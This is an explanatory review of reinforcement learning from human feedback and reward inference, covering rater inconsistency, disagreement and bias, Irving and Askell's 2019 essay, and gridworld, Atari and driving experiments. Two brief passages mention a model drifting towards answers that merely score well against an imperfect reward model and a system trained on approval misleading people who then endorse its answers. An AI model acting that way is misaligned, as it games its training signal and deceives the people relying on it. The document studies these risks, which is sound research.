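# Learning from human feedback about contested values: experiments in conversation and in simple tasks

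## How AI systems learn from human judgements, and what can go wrong on the human side

Learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It is useful when nobody can write the goal down as a rule, as with a good summary or a tactful reply. Most people can still say which of two summaries they prefer, and a system can learn from many thousands of such choices. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that another model, trained to predict human judgements, scores highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) associates RLHF more than any other tool with the rapid progress in refining language models after their initial training on web text.

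An AI system that learns from human judgements takes its idea of "better" from people, who contradict themselves, carry prejudices and disagree with one another. The trouble is greatest with contested value questions, such as whether the law should let doctors help a patient die. Informed people disagree on these questions because they weigh values differently, so there is no agreed answer to score the system against. Much of the early research avoided such questions and used video games, simulated robots and gridworlds (small simulated maps of squares on which an agent moves), where researchers knew the goal and could check the result. In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that some problems on the human side might appear only when people discuss value-laden questions in ordinary language.

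### From comparisons to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets out the basic loop. A person watches two clips, each a second or two long, of an agent playing a game or moving a simulated robot, and says which is better. The person can also call the clips equal. If the person can't compare them, the researchers drop the pair. A neural network called the reward model then learns to score behaviour so that the preferred clips tend to get higher scores. Meanwhile the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total predicted score, and its new behaviour supplies new clips to compare. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, so a task took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

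Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same idea to GPT-3, a language model that continued text but often ignored what users asked of it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters, the people who compare or score a system's outputs. The work had three steps:

1. Raters wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
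2. Raters ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs to the same prompt. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team fitted the reward model to all of them, across about 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm nudged the language model towards higher scores. A penalty kept it close to its starting point, because a model that optimises too hard against an imperfect scorer drifts towards answers that merely score well.

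In the last step, the reward model judges the answers in place of the raters, and it carries over whatever was wrong with their judgements. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fitted the language model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

There are now many variants, some of which skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the most widely used of these. The comparisons may come from people, from a carefully prompted language model or from both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). The variants still need a person, or something that imitates a person, to judge which of two outputs is better.

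### What a 75% choice rate can hide

To turn choices into scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Christiano and colleagues point out that these scores work much like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being picked. If people pick A over B 75% of the time, the odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3, so exp(r_A − r_B) = 3 and the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. A 90% rate would need a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2.

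Even this simple calculation depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the better clip is. Only 90% of answers then carry information, and the same 75% rate implies a gap of ln 3.5, about 1.25.

A larger difficulty is that very different groups of people can produce the same 75%. Suppose each person in three such groups answers the same question twice, without remembering the first time.

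| Who is answering | Share of choices for A | Chance that two different people disagree | Chance that one person changes their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers and picks A three times in four | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Three quarters always pick A, one quarter always pick B | 75% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Half always pick A, half answer at random | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |

The middle columns are identical because two strangers disagree whenever one chooses A and the other chooses B, which happens with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25. A reward model trained on one anonymous answer per person would learn the same gap of 1.1 from all three groups.

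*Inconsistency* is one person giving different answers to the same or an equivalent question, as the waverers do. *Disagreement* is different people giving different answers to the same question. Where three quarters always pick A and one quarter always pick B, people disagree but nobody is inconsistent. *Non-attitudes*, a term from survey research, are answers with no opinion behind them, like those of the people who answer at random.

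Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved the general version of this point. Anonymous forced choices show the overall lean towards A, but unless everyone picks the same option, they don't show how much lasting disagreement there is or how many people had no either-or answer to give. More data of the same kind doesn't help, but two changes to the questionnaire do. One is to ask some people twice. Subtracting the rate at which individuals contradict themselves from the rate at which two different people disagree gives a measure of the lasting division between people. In the table, that difference is zero for the waverers, 37.5 points for the firmly divided group and 12.5 points for the group in which half guess. The other change is to let people decline to choose. The proof was checked only on simulated data, and it assumes that a person's second answer is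 independent of the first. It also puts abstentions, ties and refusals in a single category, so the method can't distinguish a person who is torn between A and B from one who has never thought about the question.

Real people resemble all three groups to some degree. They can waver even when they know which option is more likely to be better. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) told survey respondents that there was a three in four chance that Candidate A was better for them and the country, then asked them to vote in four separate contests. The best strategy was to vote for A every time, but 45% did not. The election was invented and nothing was at stake, which may have exaggerated the wavering, but the result held in seven further versions, including some in which the researchers first checked that people had understood the instructions. People can also be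 firmly divided. The case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traced much of the disagreement among raters to stable personal tendencies, such as how strictly each one judged.

The group in which half the people guess is based on a model by the political scientist Philip Converse, which treats people who give unstable survey answers as guessing at random. That interpretation is disputed. In *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability*, Hill (2001) followed Swiss citizens' views on reducing pollution for nearly two years and concluded that those with unstable answers looked more ambivalent than random.

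Published agreement rates don't show whether raters disagree because they have stable differences of opinion or because each rater's choices vary from one occasion to the next. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure could come from raters splitting roughly 84 to 16 on every comparison, or from a mixture of easy comparisons and ones that divide raters almost evenly. In neither case would it show whether a dissenting rater would dissent again tomorrow. The Bradley–Terry formula can't distinguish the two explanations either, because it is compatible with both. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive it by assuming that every output has one true score and that each rater adds a fixed personal bias to it, so all the randomness comes from which rater answers. They note that the same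 formula can be derived by placing the randomness in the act of choosing.

It matters whether people are wavering or firmly divided, even though the training runs either way. For waverers, a gap of 1.1 is a fair summary, since each of them mildly favours A. In the firmly divided group, the same number describes nobody and hides how much each side cares. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type scores a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the scores for long and short. The third scores medium at 1 and the others at 0. On average, long and short summaries each earn 1.33 and medium ones earn 1. But in pairwise votes the medium summary beats each rival with 50.3% of choices, because two types mildly prefer it and only one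 strongly prefers the rival. Training on the comparisons therefore favours the medium summary, which has the lowest average score. Shirali and colleagues show that no amount of anonymous comparison data can recover the true averages.

The remaining term, *bias*, means a systematic lean in judgements towards something irrelevant or unendorsed, as opposed to random error. Bias can also produce a 75% rate. Suppose a quarter of people always pick A, a quarter always pick B, and half pick whichever output comes first on the screen. A gets 75% when it is on top. If everyone is asked again with the same layout, nobody changes their answer, so the group looks like the firmly divided one. But if B is on top, A's share falls to 25%.

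Jenke and King make the same point with a question about abortion. Adding the word "baby" might push many more people towards anti-abortion answers, but if the word appears both times people are asked, there is no reason to expect them to contradict themselves more often. Using more raters reduces random error but not a bias they share, and the reward model learns that bias as if it were part of what people want.

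Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. This can be true even of a constructed preference, one the person forms when asked, based on whatever is salient at the time. They object to giving the same treatment to answers that reflect no preference and to variation that depends on the wording or order of presentation.

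### Irving and Askell's argument

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) is an essay that brought these worries together for AI safety researchers. It started from the plan of asking people many questions about what they want and training a system on the answers. Irving and Askell argued that if people answered every question reliably and accurately, the only remaining uncertainty would be about the machine learning. They gave four reasons to expect that people would not.

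People have cognitive biases and ethical ones, such as favouring their own group, and they tend to answer direct questions with a quick reaction rather than considered judgement. They also lack knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, may depend on both medicine and law, and some questions need more expertise than any one person has. Other questions, such as which move to make in chess or how to design the best transit system for a city, take too much working out. Sometimes the correct answer depends on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back, and the proper share may differ from place to place. Irving and Askell thought one could learn the proper share by asking earlier players how much the second player *should* return, but that asking how much most people do return would measure something else.

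OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), adds that judgements of how wrong an act is can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally", and that people choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complex.

Irving and Askell still held that the idea of a right answer is meaningful. It is roughly the answer a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this end point reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell were uneasy about relying on it, since real moral judgement is messy and the ideal may not be well defined for people. They also expected people and cultures to keep disagreeing even in reflective equilibrium. In their view, a well-aligned system would recognise such a disagreement and then either act in a way that is reasonable whoever is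 right or return the question to people for more deliberation.

According to the essay, games and gridworlds might hide the problem because they put little strain on the person judging. Researchers tested their methods on tasks that AI systems could manage, since in 2019 the systems could not hold a serious discussion in natural language. Irving had done this kind of work himself, as a co-author of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which examined the effects of noise in human labels.

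The four reasons partly explain the rest. Somebody comparing two clips of a simulated robot needs no expertise, has no group to favour and reads no loaded words. But games can expose at least one human weakness, since Irving and Askell use chess and Go as their example of limited cognitive capacity. People can also waver without value-laden language. Jenke and King cite research in which people, pigeons, fish and bees spread their choices across options in very simple experiments, even though sticking to the better one would bring more reward. The argument is most plausible for biases that depend on wording, group loyalty or persuasion.

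Irving and Askell proposed running experiments without waiting for more capable AI systems, by having people play the AI's role. Designers of computer interfaces sometimes test a product in a similar way, with a hidden person playing the computer, but Irving and Askell suggested doing so openly. Their main example was debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. When the debaters and the judge are all human, social scientists can run the experiment without machine learning. Language models have since become fluent enough to act as advisers, so later researchers could study the human judge with either human or AI advisers.

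Irving and Askell also conjectured that debate might amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust when someone points out the bias would reach better answers than they could alone, while a judge who welcomes arguments that flatter a prejudice would become more prejudiced, because debaters would win by exploiting it. If so, there would be a threshold of ability above which the method works and below which it fails. They called this "only intuition". The zone in between might be very wide, the threshold might vary from question to question, and they did not know which side of it ordinary people fall on.

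The essay reported some informal trials, in which colleagues argued over a hidden picture or a question in theoretical computer science, but it presented the transcripts as illustrations, not data, so none of this was a finding. Its central claim, that problems on the human side *may* only appear in realistic discussion, is also cautious. A study that finds biased judgements in conversation makes the claim more believable, but to show that the problem appears only there, somebody also has to look for it in a simple task and fail to find it.

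### Judging the judges without an answer key

That comparison is difficult for a reason Irving and Askell recognised. They wanted methods for questions with no other source of truth, because when there is one, researchers can train a system on it directly. But without one, nobody can measure whether the method gave the right answer.

In a simple task with a known score, researchers can check how well an agent has learned from human judgements. Christiano and colleagues hid a game's real score from the agent, trained it on human comparisons, and then looked up how many points it had earned. When they taught a simulated robot to do backflips, no such score existed, so they could only watch and judge. They noted that the method would be of practical use in situations like this. Contested factual claims fall between these two cases, because people hold strong opposing beliefs about them but the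 answers can be checked. People may disagree strongly about whether crime rose in a city last year, for example, but there are records to consult. A contested value question has neither a score nor records, so researchers measure something else and hope that it correlates with good judgement.

The easiest substitute is consistency, which can be checked by asking the same person again, perhaps in other words or with the options in reverse order. Jenke and King explain that this requires that nothing relevant change between the two askings and that the person not remember the first one. People may learn something over a gap of months, and they may remember the first asking after a gap of minutes. Even when both conditions seem to hold, some inconsistency is normal. In 53 of their surveys, an average of 23% of people gave different answers to two identical two-option questions, so a study that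 reports instability on a moral topic needs a similar baseline for comparison.

Consistency checks also fail to detect errors that a rater makes every time. People who always pick the first output pass a repeat test that shows the outputs in the same order. So do people who interpret the question differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine some raters taking "helpful" to mean informative, others emotionally supportive, and others actionable. Each rater may be perfectly reliable, but their answers still don't measure the same thing.

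A more demanding substitute is stability after reflection. Researchers give people time, facts or opposing arguments and check whether they keep their answer. This comes closest to reflective equilibrium, but whoever picks the facts and arguments influences people's final answers. The measure also can't distinguish people who keep an answer out of stubbornness, or change it because an argument was slick, from people who thought carefully.

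Researchers can also ask whether a person endorses their answer, or the way they reached it. This treats people as the authorities on their own values, but the same person judges both times, with the same blind spots. Irving and Askell warned that a system trained on human approval might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people say are best. People misled by such a system will often endorse the result.

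Anyone can measure how well a person's stated preferences predict their later choices. A preference that predicts them was probably more than a passing whim, but it may reflect a bias that also affects the later choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of raters outside the training group about 70% of the time, against 72% for raters inside it. This shows that the models had learned something raters share, but not whether it is sound. Irving and Askell illustrate the danger with a news feed that learns from clicks and likes, which record what people do but may be a poor guide to what they would choose deliberately.

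These substitutes work better in combination. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a preference more likely to be genuine if it is stable over time, survives rewording, predicts actual choices and fits the person's related attitudes. An answer that fails all of these tests is poor training data, but passing them does not rule out a settled prejudice, which can also be stable, survive rewording and predict choices well.

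Experiments can sometimes expose bias in human judgements even when nobody knows the right answers. Irving and Askell discuss a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to real employers, randomly varying whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. The choice of name changed the chance of a reply. Most people agree that the name should make no difference, so the experiment could reveal a bias without establishing which applicants deserved an interview. The same design works for any feature that people agree is irrelevant. On a contested value question, they may not agree on which features are irrelevant. For example, one person may base their judgement on whether a patient who wants to die is 30 or 90, while another considers the patient's age irrelevant.

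## Experiments in games, gridworlds and robotics

Researchers know the goal in games and gridworlds, so they can measure how far human error misleads a system and how much an accurate model of that error helps. Much of the early work used people's actions instead of their ratings, but the main difficulty researchers found affects both.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that awards points for what an agent does, and searches for behaviour that earns many points. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of someone's behaviour and searches for the reward function that best explains it. The reward function is more useful than the record when circumstances change. For example, a robot that has learned that a person wants tea can plan a new route when someone moves the kettle, which it couldn't do if it had only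 copied the person's old route.

The search needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. If people always took the best action, a single slip would rule out their true goal. Researchers therefore usually assume *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to

exp(α × value of the action)

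where the value is the total reward the person can expect after taking it, and α describes how reliable the person is. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they approach perfection. If one route is worth 2 points and another is worth 1, a person with α = 1 takes the better route 73% of the time, and a person with α = 3 takes it 95% of the time. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores multiplied by α.

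A noisily rational model assumes that people's mistakes are random and less likely the worse they are, but many human errors don't fit this pattern. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A noisily rational model may predict this person's behaviour very well and still get their values wrong.

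Evans and colleagues studied the problem in a gridworld where a simulated agent looks for somewhere to eat, choosing among a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. The agent could have false beliefs, such as that a closed shop was open. It could also discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

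Hyperbolic discounting makes people abandon their plans. With k = 1 and delays counted in days, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or about 3.2, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or about 3.4, so someone who discounts this way plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 arrives, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 due the next day is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100.

An agent called Alice does the same with food. She takes the shortest route towards the café, but goes into a doughnut shop she passes. Her route suits neither goal, because she stops before the café and another doughnut shop was closer to where she started.

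In an invented example of how this can happen, the café is worth 10 to Alice and a doughnut is worth 6, with k = 1. She starts seven steps from the café, five from the doughnut shop on the way, and four from another branch in the opposite direction. At the start, the café is worth 10/8 = 1.25 to her and the two doughnut shops are worth 1 and 1.2, so she sets off for the café. When she is one step from the doughnut shop and three from the café, the doughnut is worth 6/2 = 3 and the café is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so she now prefers the doughnut. Alice did not foresee this change because she assumed she would keep weighing the options as she did at the start. Beth, another agent with similar tastes, does foresee it and takes a longer route to avoid the doughnuts.

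An observer can use the same arithmetic to infer Alice's preferences from her route. If a doughnut is worth 6, her route makes sense only if the café is worth between 9.6 and 12. With a lower value she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and with a higher one she would have resisted temptation. These limits depend on k, so the observer has to estimate her preference and her bias together. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that did this for a wide range of possible agents with different tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise. It weighted each agent by how likely it was to take the observed route. Often several explanations remained plausible. If the noodle shop was closed, for example, Beth might have been avoiding doughnuts or heading for noodles without knowing that the shop was shut.

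Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's to find out whether they were reasonable. They showed 120 participants evidence that the agent liked the café, and this group rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. Another 71 people, who were not shown this evidence, wrote explanations in their own words. They favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation, and so did the model.

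In a third experiment, participants saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, whereas a version with no pull towards the present indicated a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 participants, 27 chose the café. Evans and colleagues treated this as agreement with the model, but 27 is close to the 25 expected from random guessing. Participants' guesses about an invented agent were also a weak standard of comparison, and Evans and colleagues called for alternatives.

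### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

Evans and colleagues' program could distinguish a person's preferences from temptations because they had specified which errors it should look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without such a list. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour, including the person's skill, ignorance and biases. The observer must infer both the goals and the planner from behaviour alone. For any goal, some planner would have produced the same behaviour.

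Take a person who always chooses tea over coffee. All four of these explanations fit.

| Supposed goal | Supposed planner | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
| Likes tea | Always picks the best option | Tea |
| Hates tea | Always picks the worst option | Tea |
| Doesn't care | Follows a fixed habit | Tea |
| Likes coffee | Tries to pick the best option but mixes up the two | Tea |

More observation doesn't help, because a person who perfectly pursues a goal and one who perfectly fails at the opposite goal behave identically in every situation. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, just as two minus signs cancel. The difference would matter to the person, because a helper who accepted the wrong explanation would try to keep tea away from a tea drinker.

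When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the perfect failure is about as simple as the perfect pursuer, since the program needs only two extra minus signs. The explanation that appeals to habit is among the simplest, because it has to reproduce everything the person does but needn't specify which parts were mistakes. A sensible account of a real person has to describe those mistakes in great detail. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to include this effect and also the fact that it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

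They proved that the reversed and empty explanations are simple, provided the programming language can express operations such as negation briefly. They argued only informally that sensible explanations are more complicated, and they called this a conjecture.

Their solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. These cannot come from observing behaviour alone. People routinely rely on them when they judge one another to be irrational, and their judgements often agree. Noisy rationality is also a normative assumption, because it excludes the perfect failure by supposing that people tend to choose what they want. The same problem arises for RLHF, since a rater's answer is also behaviour. A reward model makes sense only if raters usually pick the output they consider better.

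The assumption is harmless for tea, but people may disagree about it when the question involves contested values. When a patient refuses treatment, one observer may see fear overriding a wish to live, while another sees a considered decision. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of them.

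### Simulated people with known errors

To test a method for correcting human errors, researchers need to know what the person really wanted. This is hard with real people, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality*, because nobody can observe a person's true reward function and everyone has a mixture of biases, some of them perhaps undiscovered. Researchers could ask people what they want, but interpreting the answers would require assumptions about the same biases. Most experiments on the subject therefore used simulated people programmed with a goal and a bias.

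In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could discover a bias by itself. They simulated six kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 gridworlds in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly. The others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or subject to temptation like Alice or Beth. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. The network learned to imitate how a simulated person planned, and the researchers then ran it in reverse to find the reward.

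Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the network needed either extra information or an added assumption. In one method, Shah and colleagues gave it the true goal for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples. In another, they gave it no goals but first trained it to plan perfectly, which built in the assumption that people are roughly rational. They scored each method by the share of the maximum possible reward that an agent could earn by pursuing the inferred goal. On average, assuming that people were perfectly rational gave 67%, and assuming that they were noisily rational gave 80%. Learning the bias gave about 86% without known goals and 90% with them.

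Shah and colleagues were still not encouraged, because the network could only approximate planning. For a simulated person who made no mistakes, an exact planning method scored 98%, while the network scored about 87%. They concluded that the approximation lowered scores more than learning the bias raised them. Their full results are more mixed. The exact method did best for all six simulated people without noise, including the biased ones, but it failed badly for several of the noisy ones, scoring below 9% in two cases. It averaged 72% overall.

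When the researchers removed the assumption that people are roughly rational, the score for the simulated person who planned perfectly fell from 88.5% to 2.6%. Yet the network's accuracy in predicting this person's moves with the walls rearranged rose from 64% to 72%. It had learned to predict the behaviour without learning the goal, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest. This is a reason to be cautious about reward models that predict raters' choices well.

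Chan and colleagues found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. They created eight types of irrationality by changing one part at a time of the Bellman equation, a standard planning formula in which the value of a situation is the reward from the best next action plus the value of the situation it leads to. The types included random slips, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control, and several forms of short-sightedness. In small, randomly generated environments, seven of the eight types had at least one setting that made the person's goal easier to infer than a rational person's, as long as the observer knew the bias.

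In a driving simulation, a driver's behaviour revealed more about the driver's goal when the driver planned fewer steps ahead. The goal could take four forms, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same in all four cases. This left an observer's uncertainty at 1.383, close to the maximum of 1.386 (ln 4), which corresponds to four equally likely goals. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and otherwise merged into traffic. This reduced the uncertainty to 0.690, roughly what remains after ruling out two of the four goals.

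The benefit can disappear if the observer has the wrong model. In one of Chan and colleagues' gridworlds, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the two rewards must be almost equally attractive. Errors like this could make the observer's conclusions worse than their initial guess. In many cases, though, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

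Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate such a model needs to be, and proved one alarming result and one reassuring one. The alarming result applies to continuous actions, such as pressing a pedal by any amount. For any model and any record of behaviour, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose goal the observer would get badly wrong. The proof constructs a person who behaves oddly only at the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues thought such a person was unlikely to exist.

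For more natural kinds of behaviour, they proved that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

where c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the upper limit on the error in the reward. The main condition is roughly that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. This sounds obvious, but Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task in which it fails. They also assumed that a correct model would point to a single reward, which sets aside the problem that several goals may fit the same behaviour.

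Their experiments were consistent with the reassuring result. Most used simulated people, but in one, ten real people tried to land a spacecraft in a video game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the assumed model of the players came closer to how they really played. But the researchers trained a single network to imitate all ten players' combined flights, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people differ from one another.

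### Real people teaching a known goal

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared human raters with a synthetic rater, a program that always preferred the clip with more points. On simulated robots, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. In seven Atari games, agents trained on human labels usually did about as well as those trained on synthetic labels or slightly worse, and human labels often gave results similar to 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human labels were less effective because people made mistakes, different contractors judged differently, and labels arrived at an uneven rate, which concentrated them on a narrow range of situations. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

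In two tasks, human raters did better than the program. In the first, which used a simulated four-legged robot, the researchers asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The official score also included a bonus for staying upright, but the raters' preferences proved more useful than the bonus. The second task was the racing game Enduro, in which an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely earns points for it. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, which helped the agent learn. A researcher who measured these raters' accuracy against the official score would have counted some of their most useful judgements as mistakes.

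Whether a judgement counts as a mistake also depends on what the rater was trying to judge. Most methods assume that raters prefer the clip in which the agent earns more points, but a rater may instead prefer the clip that shows better decisions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a grid-based delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin it collects and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

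Suppose that in one clip the vehicle makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In a second clip, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. The first clip scores 2 points more, so if people judge by points, the usual formula predicts that they will choose it 88% of the time. But the vehicle in the first clip ends up six squares farther from the destination, so its whole journey will be worth four points less. If people instead judge by the quality of the decisions, the same formula predicts that they will choose the first clip only 2% of the time.

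Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all their participants the scoring rules so that everyone had the same goal, then tried to change how people turned that goal into choices. Some groups saw the relevant figure for each clip on screen. The researchers trained other groups to calculate it, and these groups judged clips from either the same game or a new one. For the remaining groups, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

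| What the researchers changed | People per group | Did choices shift towards judging by points? | Did choices shift towards judging by decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

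Participants who had learned to judge decisions and then switched games reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the task had tired them. These participants also had less room to improve, since people already tended to judge by decisions without being told to. This tendency suggests that the usual assumption about points poorly describes how people compare clips.

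The interventions generally led to better reward models, but not always. People trained to count points made choices that followed the intended rule more closely, but the system learned less well from those choices. In another version of the game, with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the points in the clip and the vehicle's prospects afterwards. Instead, people shifted significantly towards judging by decisions. Most groups had about ten people, who each made many choices, so the statistical tests are stronger evidence about these participants than about raters in general.

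Because everyone had the same goal, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could attribute the differences to how people expressed it. On a contested value question, it is much harder to separate the goal from how people express it. Some people think an act should be judged by its results, others by the decision behind it, and that is itself a moral disagreement. Telling raters which standard to use would partly decide the question.

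Raters may also consider what the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can drive along the edge of a cliff or take a longer, safer road. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one, so a rater who overestimates the car's skill may teach it to take the cliff road, where it could drive off the edge.

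They first tested this with simulated raters in a gridworld with cliffs. When the agent never moved at random, raters who knew this taught it to earn 7.92 points on average, while raters who thought it moved at random 30% of the time taught it to earn only 1.71. When the agent moved at random half the time, it averaged −7.36 points with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who thought it never did. Raters with accurate beliefs got the best result at three of the four levels of randomness.

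Dandekar and colleagues then asked real people to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one video in each pair showed a faster manoeuvre and the other a more cautious one. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had seen no introductory video. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. Quality checks removed 113 of the 259 participants, and the researchers analysed only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident.

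Even if the effect is real, it may not be a bias, because someone who has seen a car crash has good reason to want that car to slow down. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the current agent behaves, but they distinguish a representative sample of its behaviour from a selection made to steer the raters' answers.

### People who are still working out what they want

All of these participants knew the goal or could easily understand it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines the different problem of learning from somebody who is still discovering their own preferences. For example, a person might try films of several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. The paper's analysis is mathematical and includes no experiments.

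An observer who knows only that a viewer's choices become nearly as good as possible on average can learn which genre is a best choice, but little else. The proof uses someone who picks the same option every time. A viewer who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else, or may like all genres equally and have settled on one.

The observer can learn much more if the viewer is noisily rational and gradually forms an accurate idea of their own tastes. Such a viewer still sometimes chooses less enjoyable films, and the observer can infer from the proportions how much they like each genre. Suppose they watch thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror films 10%. The gap in value is ln 2 divided by α between thrillers and comedies, and ln 3 divided by α between comedies and horror. The viewer's early experiments distort these proportions, but less over time. As in Chan and colleagues'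 driving simulation, an observer can learn from a person's imperfect choices as long as the observer understands how the person makes them.

Even this theory assumes that the viewer has true tastes. If a preference is constructed, there may be no true preference to converge on. A person who has never thought about assisted dying might reach one view after reading about a patient in pain and another after reading about a patient under pressure from relatives. More observations would not show which view was the true preference. Gridworld studies avoid this problem because the researcher gives the simulated or real participant a goal at the start.

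Even in a simple game about a delivery vehicle, the question "Which path do you prefer?" turned out to be ambiguous. The researchers could list the possible interpretations and calculate what each one implied. Nobody has a similar list for "fair" or "harmful", and people may reject an interpretation of these words for moral reasons as well as linguistic ones.

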